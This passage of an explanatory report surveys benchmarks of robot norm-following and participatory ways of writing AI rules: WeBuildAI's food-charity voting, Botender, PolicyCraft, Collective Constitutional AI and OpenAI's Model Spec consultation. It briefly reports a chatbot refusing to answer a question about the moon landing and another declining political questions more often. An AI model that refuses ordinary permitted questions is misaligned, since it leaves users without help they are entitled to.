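### What current models do without a list

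Collecting norms this way would be unnecessary if a capable AI model could already identify the relevant norms or learn them on arrival. Three benchmarks from 2026 test parts of this idea.

In *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), models plan actions for a robot in 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, the robot can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions don't mention, for example by using a crossing or walking straight across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They never washed a used dish or returned a shared object to its place unprompted. When the instructions stated the norm, compliance rose to 63.8 per cent.

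Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Help given | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database of 150,000 entries | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small model wrote after looking at the scene | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant objects and where they were, with no norm | 67.1% | 50.2% |
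| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms hardly helped, but pointing out the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. The model had apparently learned many of the norms but failed to recognize when they applied. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so a better search might have helped more. Still, the result suggests that a list of general norms from online workers would add little to what a model has already learned. A community can contribute more by identifying the details that matter in its own building, such as which closed door means someone is resting.

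Stating what matters may not be enough if it conflicts with what a model tends to do. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested this in *Robot Values* with RobotValues, a set of 8,707 household scenes. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. Ten small models used in robotics tended to choose actions that served safety or fitted people's routines, and seldom chose those that protected privacy.

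The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the one behind a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time. When the two values conflicted, it did so only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent of the time; random choice would have scored about 20 per cent. A resident who asked a robot using one of these models to put her privacy first could find that the request had almost no effect.

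More training on the benchmark raised one model's score in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent, so the problem is fixable. Larger models might also do better. But language models wrote the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, so the "right" answer for each value came from other AI models rather than from households.

### Learning a norm that nobody has written down

The norms in both of those benchmarks could have appeared in the models' training data. A care home also has customs that exist nowhere else, such as who may change the television channel or how residents queue for snacks. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether a newcomer can learn a local norm from scratch.

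The newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where six to ten agents move about a grid and follow a hidden norm. Li and colleagues made up 50 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. Some norms close off an area or an exit, and others require a queue to bend in a particular way. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks it for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to use whatever it has concluded about the norm to complete new tasks without breaking it.

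| Newcomer | Finished the task without breaking the norm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure is for the best performer on each of 25 norms, so an average person would score lower. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol give the clearest comparison, because they show that it could follow most of the norms once it knew them but often failed to work them out.

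The models learned mainly from breaking the norm themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule, but dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, either alone or combined with their own experience.

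This would be a bad way for a robot to learn in a care home, because residents would have to put up with each violation before the robot learned to avoid it. The robot would also depend on residents to react, so it would pick up the norms of the people who complain most. In NormGym, every violation brings an immediate and public penalty, but a resident who depends on the staff may say nothing when a robot comes in without knocking.

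NormGym may exaggerate the difficulty, since real customs usually have some purpose that a model could guess, and newer models may score higher. But for now, asking people and writing down their answers looks much more reliable than leaving a robot to infer a local norm. People would still need to watch the robot afterwards, because the models in NormAct broke the rule more than a third of the time even when they were given it.

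### When the norm itself is unjust

An accurate record of a community's norms can include norms that are wrong. Suppose the staff of a care home habitually talk to visiting relatives about residents as if the residents weren't there, and expect each other to do so because it saves time. Enough people follow and demand this practice for it to meet Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm. A robot that learned it would ask a visiting daughter questions about her mother while ignoring the mother herself. A new member of staff might feel uneasy about the habit, but the robot never would, so it might even entrench it.

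Malle and colleagues reply that the Norm Learning Game can expose such problems. Because the game takes place offline, the robot can compare the feedback of all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. The teachers may then notice "limitations, biases, or contradictions in their own norm system" and perhaps raise them for discussion in the community.

This could work when people apply a norm unevenly. If teachers required the robot to knock at most doors but not at those of residents with dementia, it could report the difference, and the staff might realise that they had been treating some people with less respect. It would not work for the staff who talk over residents if they did so consistently, because the robot can't find a contradiction when a community routinely treats a group badly.

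The reply also depends on who plays. The method draws teachers from the community where the robot will work, but nurses are easier to recruit than patients who are ill or about to go home. If ten nurses and one patient correct the same norm, someone has to decide how to combine their answers, and the 2020 paper doesn't include a method for this. Hsiung and colleagues list disagreement as a fundamental problem for future work and suggest that the robot might ask people to resolve it.

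The definition partly solves this problem because it ties every norm to a community, and a care home contains more than one. A team could record the residents' norms separately from the staff's. The robot's designers would then see that the residents want it to speak to them directly and the staff do not, a conflict that a single averaged force would hide. The home would still have to settle the matter, perhaps by a vote or by agreeing on a written rule, but the residents' objection would already be on record.

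## A food charity whose stakeholders trained and voted on its algorithm

When residents and staff want different things from a robot, someone has to combine their judgments into one rule, which is called *aggregation*. A food charity in Pittsburgh tried a method that let people vote on every decision without being present. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe building a small statistical model of each participant's judgment and using it to vote on that person's behalf.

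The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away and finds non-profit organisations to take it, such as shelters and food pantries. Volunteers deliver the food in their own cars. The algorithm recommends recipients on a screen and involves no robot, but a hospital robot would need the same kind of rule to decide which ward to serve first.

### Nearest, neediest or everyone in turn

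Before the project, the charity's dispatchers matched donations to recipients by hand, and each handled more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose whoever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. In interviews for Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017), the manager admitted that she might favour a place because its staff answered the phone or a child there had smiled at her.

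The interviewers showed people three possible rules: give each donation to the nearest recipient, give every recipient an equal chance, or give those in greater need a better chance. Donors liked short journeys or helping the neediest, and none preferred equal chances. Three of the five volunteers preferred equal chances, partly because that rule left no room for discrimination. Another volunteer objected to the nearest-recipient rule because it would push out Black neighbourhoods, which were far from the donors. All five food pantry clients thought need should count most.

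But people who agreed that need should count could not agree on how to measure it. Three of the five people from recipient organisations declined to rank the possible measures. One did not know whose hunger mattered more, "whether they were hungry for 10 years or 10 weeks". Past deliveries also mattered, because a pantry that lost a monthly draw would wait another month for fresh food.

### Who got a vote

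For WeBuildAI, Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers through the charity's mailing list and included all the staff who oversaw the matching. All but one of the participants they asked thought voting power should depend on a person's role. The researchers averaged the shares people proposed for each group, then divided each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
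|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One employee therefore counted for more than eight donors. Participants gave the staff the most weight because the staff ran the service and knew it best. Donors generally gave themselves the least, since their part ends when the food leaves the building.

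The clients, who eat the food, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely knew how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from the recipient organisations were supposed to represent the clients' interests. But in the earlier interviews, all the clients had favoured need, while most of the recipient staff found equal chances fairer in practice. One client had suggested a vote on which factors should count. All the participants were white except for one Asian person, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers.

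### Turning judgments into a model

Each participant first saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed on eight factors: travel time, number of clients, local access to fresh food, median income, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations in the past three months, and whether the food was a common type.

The software then looked for a set of weights that would explain the person's choices:

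score of a recipient = weight₁ × factor₁ + weight₂ × factor₂ + …

People are inconsistent, so the method assumes they see each score with some random error. The further apart two scores are, the more likely the person is to choose the higher one. The software adjusts the weights to make the person's actual choices as likely as possible.

For example, suppose a pantry is 12 minutes away in an area with 18 per cent poverty, and a shelter is 42 minutes away in an area with 54 per cent. Both factors run from 0 to 60, so dividing by 60 gives the pantry 0.2 for travel and 0.3 for poverty, and the shelter 0.7 and 0.9. A participant with weights of -0.5 for travel and +0.6 for poverty would score the pantry at 0.08 and the shelter at 0.19, and so prefer the shelter. If the poverty weight were only 0.3, the scores would be -0.01 and -0.08, and the participant would prefer the pantry. These invented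 weights show how the model turns a general concern for poor people into a specific number of extra minutes of travel.

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to each factor. Writing the rules changed some people's minds. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models.

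Finally, the participants compared the two models without knowing which was which. The researchers showed each participant graphs of the models' weights and the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers to 50 new comparisons. Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the model trained on their comparisons, and five chose their written rules. One man kept his rules even though they matched only 76 per cent of his answers, against 90 per cent for the trained model. He thought a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices.

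The way people were asked could also affect what they wanted. The rules one employee wrote favoured poor areas, but the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and the model trained on her answers favoured short journeys. She chose the model over her rules. Because she held about 15 of the 100 votes, that choice mattered more than the opinion of the whole donor group.

The other eight participants left before the checking stage, but their models still voted. Four of the eight were donors, so most of the participating donors never approved the models that voted for them.

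### The Borda count

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a *Borda count*. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The recipient with the most points comes top. Suppose that an employee, a volunteer and a pantry worker each rank a food pantry, an after-school club and a shelter:

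| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
| Pantry worker | Club | Pantry | Shelter |

The club gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the pantry 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the shelter 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. All three would have tied if only first choices counted, but the club wins under Borda because nobody ranked it last.

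The groups' voting shares can change the result. If each voter stands for their whole group, the employee's points count 46 times, the volunteer's 19 times and the pantry worker's 24 times. The pantry then gets 92 + 0 + 24 = 116, the club 46 + 19 + 48 = 113 and the shelter 38, so the pantry wins. This example leaves out the donors' 11 votes, which could return the club to first place.

The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice. Participants liked having a person who might have information the software lacked, such as which organisation would bake peaches into pies.

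### How the algorithm compared with the dispatchers

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity handled over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
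| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but the drives got slightly shorter. The algorithm also spread donations more evenly and reached poorer areas. These results together are better evidence for the algorithm than the even spread alone, since choosing recipients at random also spread donations evenly, with a Gini index of 32.

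These results come from a simulation in which every volunteer accepts every trip. Real volunteers might decline some trips. One had told the earlier interviewers that she avoided some parts of the city when her son was in the car. The simulation also can't show that participation caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one that researchers wrote alone using the same eight factors.

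All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight felt more warmly towards the charity after taking part, some because they had found the decisions so hard themselves. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. One had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time, but began to doubt this when she saw their models.

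Openness made one volunteer trust the charity less, because she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. The team that built the system gathered these findings by interviewing a small group of volunteers.

### Later use

The 2019 paper ended with plans to put the system into daily use and to include clients. It's unclear whether either happened at 412 Food Rescue. The charity now uses a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, which it says helps dispatchers spread donations to newer or underserved organisations, according to Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution*. That was one of WeBuildAI's aims, but the feature may be unrelated to the participants' models.

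The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes further work with an international food rescue organisation and on applying the framework more widely. Procaccia's Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) uses *WeBuildAI* to teach "virtual democracy", and *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) tests new methods on the models of 18 *WeBuildAI* stakeholders.

### How a minority can keep losing

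The same models vote on every donation, so people who lose one decision will probably lose similar ones. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this problem for a related method that Noothigattu and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. That method fits weights to each person's choices about self-driving cars and then averages the weights.

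Feffer and colleagues imagine a population with two groups, each of which agrees internally, and ask how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. Under averaging, a 30 per cent minority wins fewer than 30 per cent of these disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Geometry shows why. Draw each group's weights as an arrow of the same length, so that the angle θ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. Averaging produces a new arrow between them, closer to the majority's. If the minority's share of the population is α, the angle φ between the new arrow and the majority's is given by:

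tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

If the cases to be decided are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins φ/θ of the disputes. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° (mild disagreement) | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 180° (exact opposites) | 0% |

The minority does even worse when people report their preferences strategically, because the majority can exaggerate its own preferences enough to cancel out the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues found that a stable outcome doesn't always exist, but whenever one does, the majority wins every dispute.

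WeBuildAI used a Borda count rather than averaged weights, but a Borda count also adds everyone's points together, so if 60 per cent of the votes rank the recipients in one order and 40 per cent in the reverse order, the majority's favourite wins every time. Lee and colleagues thought answering strategically was unlikely to help anyone, because each person's model affects so many unpredictable decisions. That is plausible for 23 people helping a charity, but less so for an organised group that depends on the outcome.

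The problem was probably mild at 412 Food Rescue, because participants generally wanted food to go to nearby and poorer recipients and disagreed mainly about how to balance distance against poverty. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and found that participants' preferences differed more in strength than in direction. However, the people most likely to disagree may not have taken part.

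### What participants could not vote on

Researchers chose the eight factors that participants weighted. They picked the ones that people had mentioned most often in interviews and that had reliable data. The list left out how quickly an organisation could hand out food, which interviewees had considered important. It also omitted clients' tastes, although the manager had once offered mangoes to a pantry because it served many families from Southeast Asia.

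The researchers hid each organisation's address and type because these might reveal its clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudice. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that participants could instruct their models to make up for past neglect of Black neighbourhoods only indirectly, through poverty, income or past deliveries. They also could not tell their models to treat an animal shelter, which was one of the participating recipients, differently from a food pantry. Participants could have raised such points directly in a vote on written principles.

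### Proposed remedies

One remedy Feffer and colleagues discuss is *random dictatorship*, in which the software picks one participant at random for each decision and follows that person's model. A 30 per cent minority would then decide about 30 per cent of the donations. People would also have no reason to exaggerate, because their answers would matter only when the software picked them.

However, a random draw ignores how much people care. If most participants slightly preferred large organisations, and a few small shelters badly needed the food, most draws would still go against the shelters. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large in theory, but found only a limited loss in the food data.

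Another option is to replace the average with a median. Suppose five people give poverty weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. If the last person exaggerates and reports 5, the average rises from 0.42 to 1.24, but the median stays at 0.3. A median therefore discourages exaggeration, but a minority's sincere views may not move it either.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximising the total benefit while keeping every person or group above a minimum level, or floor. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Without a floor, some people did worse than if the system had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and somebody still had to decide how high to set it.

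A minority could also save its influence for later decisions. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for citizens to fund projects, based on the Method of Equal Shares, in which every voter gets the same virtual budget and pays towards the winning projects they support. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how their budget was spent. In a food charity, people who got their way all week would have less budget left on Friday, so the others could outbid them.

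Discussion might resolve some disputes before a vote. The employee, for example, questioned her own assumptions after seeing the volunteers' models. Lee and colleagues suggest public deliberation for communities more divided than this one. But counting the votes differently could not have helped the pantry's clients, because none of the 23 models was theirs.

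## Groups writing an AI system's rules in plain language

The people who trained the food charity's algorithm could weight eight factors but could not add others. A group that writes rules in ordinary sentences can include whatever matters to it, and a language model can act on those sentences directly. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets members of an online community write such rules together for an AI agent they share.

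Rules written as sentences, unlike weights and numbers, can mean different things to different people. Two people can vote for "be respectful" and expect opposite behavior from the agent, and neither will notice until it acts. Botender is mainly meant to help people notice such disagreements earlier.

### A shared bot on Discord

The chat platform Discord is divided into "servers", communities with their own members and channels. Many servers use bots to welcome newcomers or enforce rules, but outsiders write most of these bots and offer few settings. With Botender, members describe each of the bot's tasks in two short texts, a *trigger* for when the bot should act and an *action* for what it should do. One group of friends wrote the trigger "Detect angry or aggressive language" and told the bot to reply like an old-time cowboy calming his horse. When someone posts a message, one AI agent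 checks it against the triggers, and if a trigger fits, a second agent writes the reply. Both agents run on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1.

Members with access can propose a new task or a change to an old one. Each proposal gets a page, where others can edit the wording, and a discussion thread on Discord. Before saving an edit, a member must look at several test cases, which pair invented messages with the bot's actual replies, and mark at least one reply as good or bad. Botender saves the marked cases and runs them again after every later edit, so members can see whether fixing one problem has brought back another.

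Kuo and colleagues call the generated cases "case-based provocations". Earlier research had found that people new to writing instructions for language models tend to have a single situation in mind. The provocations therefore look for three common faults:

- Ambiguous wording. People and models may disagree about what counts as "inappropriate language".
- Wording that is too narrow. A list of banned words catches innocent uses and misses insults that aren't on it.
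- Side effects on the community. A bot that enforces the rules too strictly may drive newcomers away.

For each fault, one language model picks out a suspect phrase and a second writes a message meant to expose the problem. The bot replies to the message, and a third model checks whether the reply illustrates the fault. A final model chooses five of the cases that pass.

Suppose the instruction is "when someone uses inappropriate language, ask them to be kind". The first model might pick out the word "inappropriate", and the second might write "that boss fight was damn hard" in the gaming channel. If the bot then tells the player to be kind, some members will think it has done its job and others will find it insufferable, but they can argue about a reply they have all seen.

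A proposal can go live once it has three upvotes, a threshold each server can change. Members must rate at least one saved case before they vote.

### Ninety raters and six servers

Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people with experience of online communities to test whether provocations do more than ordinary test cases. Each person read one of nine instructions and two sets of five cases, one from Botender and one from a generator of ordinary tests, without knowing which was which. Most said Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instruction. Its individual cases also got higher average ratings, 4.1 against 3.5 for revealing improvements and 3.9 against 3.2 for being likely to divide opinion. However, the raters were guessing what other people might disagree about, and the bot was not going to be used in their own communities.

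The five-day trial involved people who were. Thirty-one members of six servers took part:

| Server | Participants | All members | Proposals | Saved cases | Tasks deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 166 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 3 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Research laboratory | 6 | 27 | 23 | 204 | 10 |
| Gaming group | 6 | 50 | 37 | 183 | 17 |
| Friends and their friends | 5 | 66 | 28 | 165 | 16 |
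| Student hackathon organisation | 6 | 429 | 14 | 68 | 4 |

Each participant earned $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. The amount of work they did is therefore weak evidence of what a community would do unprompted. Participants made 59 per cent of their edits in response to a specific case and 37 per cent in response to a general concern, and Botender had generated 95 per cent of the cases they saved.

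The test cases made one group less willing to approve a proposal and another more willing. The close friends were considering a "gaslighting bot" but hesitated to approve it when they saw how it dismissed people's feelings. Some members of the gaming group were uneasy about a task that mentioned religion, but they approved it after seeing in the test cases that the replies were harmless.

On a seven-point scale, participants agreed strongly that the cases helped them improve the bot (6.31 on average) and less strongly that the cases brought out differences of opinion (5.45). The band's fans disagreed about hardly anything. They may have shared the same views, or the cases may not have covered the issues that would have divided them.

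Participants also ran into faults in the system. Botender didn't warn them when two tasks might conflict. Marking a reply as bad didn't teach the bot anything, though one person had expected it to, so somebody still had to rewrite the instruction. The bot could read only one message at a time, so it couldn't follow a conversation or remember a birthday. It could reply to messages but not block them.

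A more serious limit is that only 31 of the six servers' 594 members designed anything, and all 31 were administrators or active members. At the default threshold, three people in the student organisation could decide how a bot treated 429 people. The gaming group deployed a task in which the bot praises or scolds people as if they were dogs whenever they bark in the chat. The task's trigger begins with the claim that everyone on the server owns a dog and enjoys this game, but 44 of the 50 members had no part in writing it.

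Botender also leaves administrators' existing power in place. Only an administrator can install it, and only administrators can see the channel for designing the bot until they let others in. One participant with administrator rights wanted to remove tasks without waiting for upvotes, and was the only one of the 31 who did not want to keep using the system. Kuo and colleagues point out that a server could allow such removals by setting the upvote threshold to one and letting a single person edit.

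Thirty of 31 wanting to continue is still a good result for a five-day-old tool.

### Where the case method came from

Many of the same researchers had already tried the method on rules for people. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) had students in two university classes write the rules for using generative AI in their coursework. For each concrete case, such as a student using AI to brainstorm a project, the software separates whether the rule as written would allow it from whether it *should* be allowed. When most students' votes on what should be allowed disagree with the rule, the software shows a yellow warning beside it.

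Checking a rule against specific cases helps a group work out what it is arguing about. If the students agree about a case, the problem is the rule's wording, which they can fix, but if they disagree, they need to discuss the case before rewording will help. In one class, a draft rule allowed AI for brainstorming only if the ideas ultimately came from the students. A student added a case that the rule would forbid but that most of the group thought acceptable. Someone rewrote the rule, and after more revisions it won majority support. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for moving back and forth between principles and particular judgments until they fit.

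The trial lasted three days, and 68 students took part. In each class, the researchers randomly gave one group the full software and the other a version without the tools for cases.

| Group | Students | Rules proposed | Rules with majority support | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, with cases | 20 | 19 | 14 (74%) | 0.47 |
| Class 1, without | 22 | 31 | 7 (23%) | 0.64 |
| Class 2, with cases | 12 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 0.27 |
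| Class 2, without | 14 | 19 | 7 (37%) | 0.50 |

The last column is the entropy of the votes. For a rule with a share *p* of upvotes and *q* of downvotes, this is:

entropy = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

The disagreement score is 1 when a group splits evenly and 0 when everyone votes the same way. A rule that passed 18 to 1 scores 0.30, and one that failed 4 to 13 scores 0.79. A rule that everyone votes against also scores 0, so the score measures agreement, not popularity.

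The percentages overstate the difference in the second class, where the two groups had eight and seven well-supported rules. The group without cases had proposed more rules that failed. In the first class, the group with cases produced twice as many successful rules as the group without them. Students from outside the classes rated the winning rules without knowing where they came from, and saw no significant difference in quality. Some liked being able to look up exactly what was allowed, while one found the case-based set "a little too comprehensive".

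Kuo and colleagues conclude that the method produces rules with more support among the people who wrote them, but not necessarily better rules in general. That seems right, and support is much of what matters for a community's own rules. However, two of the researchers, who were the students' instructors, had the final say. They merged and refined the winning rules into the official policy and then asked for comments.

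PolicyCraft had AI assistants that could suggest cases, but 32 students used them only 26 times in three days, and some preferred cases from their own lives. Botender made generated cases part of every edit, so people don't have to invent them, but fewer cases may then come from real problems in the community.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Both systems need a group small enough for members to read each other's comments. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried to get rules from a sample of a whole country's population.

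Anthropic was already training its models with *Constitutional AI*, a method that starts from a written list of principles, the "constitution". A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a model then judges which better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training rewards responses like the one chosen. A sentence in the constitution can therefore shape a chatbot's behaviour without anyone rating thousands of answers by hand.

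For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot that included them had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements to show what a useful one looked like, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities".

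Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent that can send email could report illegal activity, so today the statement would raise a question about how the agent should behave.

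### Agreement across groups

Huang and colleagues chose a measure meant to stop a majority from winning every time, as it can under the food charity's Borda count. Software first sorted the participants into groups according to how they had voted, and found two, with about two-thirds of people in one and a third in the other. Each statement's score was then the share who agreed in the first group multiplied by the share who agreed in the second:

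score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 99 per cent of the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 87 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.64. A second statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74, although it is slightly less popular overall. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would go into the constitution.

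*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and the arithmetic partly supports this. The measure protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If a tenth of the people in each of two groups share a disability and all of them oppose a statement, the statement can still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass easily.

The researchers also made choices that the participants never saw. They chose a cut-off that gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, to make the two easier to compare. They merged similar statements, then reworded each one as an instruction for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues had several people merge the statements independently and settle their differences by consensus, and they published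 the data so that others could check.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. The public's principles also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

### How the two models compared

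The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, down to the random seed.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in chess-style ratings from human judges | 6 | 8 |
| Stereotyping, in nine categories such as disability | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

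The public's rules did not measurably reduce the model's abilities, and the model relied less on stereotypes. Some of the largest improvements were in stereotyping about disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But a test of stereotyping covers only a small part of what participants had asked for.

Human judges also compared the models on harm, and the ratings differed by 22 points. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model did better. A 22-point gap means the judges chose the higher-rated model only about 53 per cent of the time.

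The models did answer differently on some topics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model seemed to decline political questions more often, and it matched Americans' opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum. Wanting an objective chatbot could lead to either explaining or declining to answer.

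Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a later work on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that the question was still open. Participants also never reviewed the finished model's behavior to say whether it matched what they had meant. By contrast, members of a Discord server using Botender could read the bot's replies before they voted. The constitution also gave no guidance on resolving conflicts between principles, so this was left to the model.

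Anthropic used a small part of the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The company's own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

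Without reading the Model Spec, each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

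Asking people about examples avoids the problem that they can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it, but somebody then has to infer a rule from their rankings. OpenAI tried two ways of doing this. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement and proposed changes. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes by hand. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI never asked participants whether the resulting proposals were what they wanted.

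The proposals then went to internal review. According to a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had shown substantial support for allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants had also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change until it had done more research.

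OpenAI had a fair point about manipulation. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a message that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous when a campaign sends a million versions of it. The people at risk are mostly voters who weren't in the survey. But participants had no chance to hear this argument and reconsider, and no way to challenge the company if they were unconvinced, which places the process at the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder.

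In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others that the researchers had supplied. The criteria show how much one list of rules can leave out. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

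When new answers were scored against these criteria, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time, so a rule that predicts a group's preferences can still be a poor guide to one person's.

OpenAI's staff still write the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final version. Dozens of employees have contributed text. Public feedback has led to many changes, but it is one input among several. The company also argues that better models will still need written rules, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". If that is true, it matters a good deal who is allowed to write them.

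### Robot constitutions

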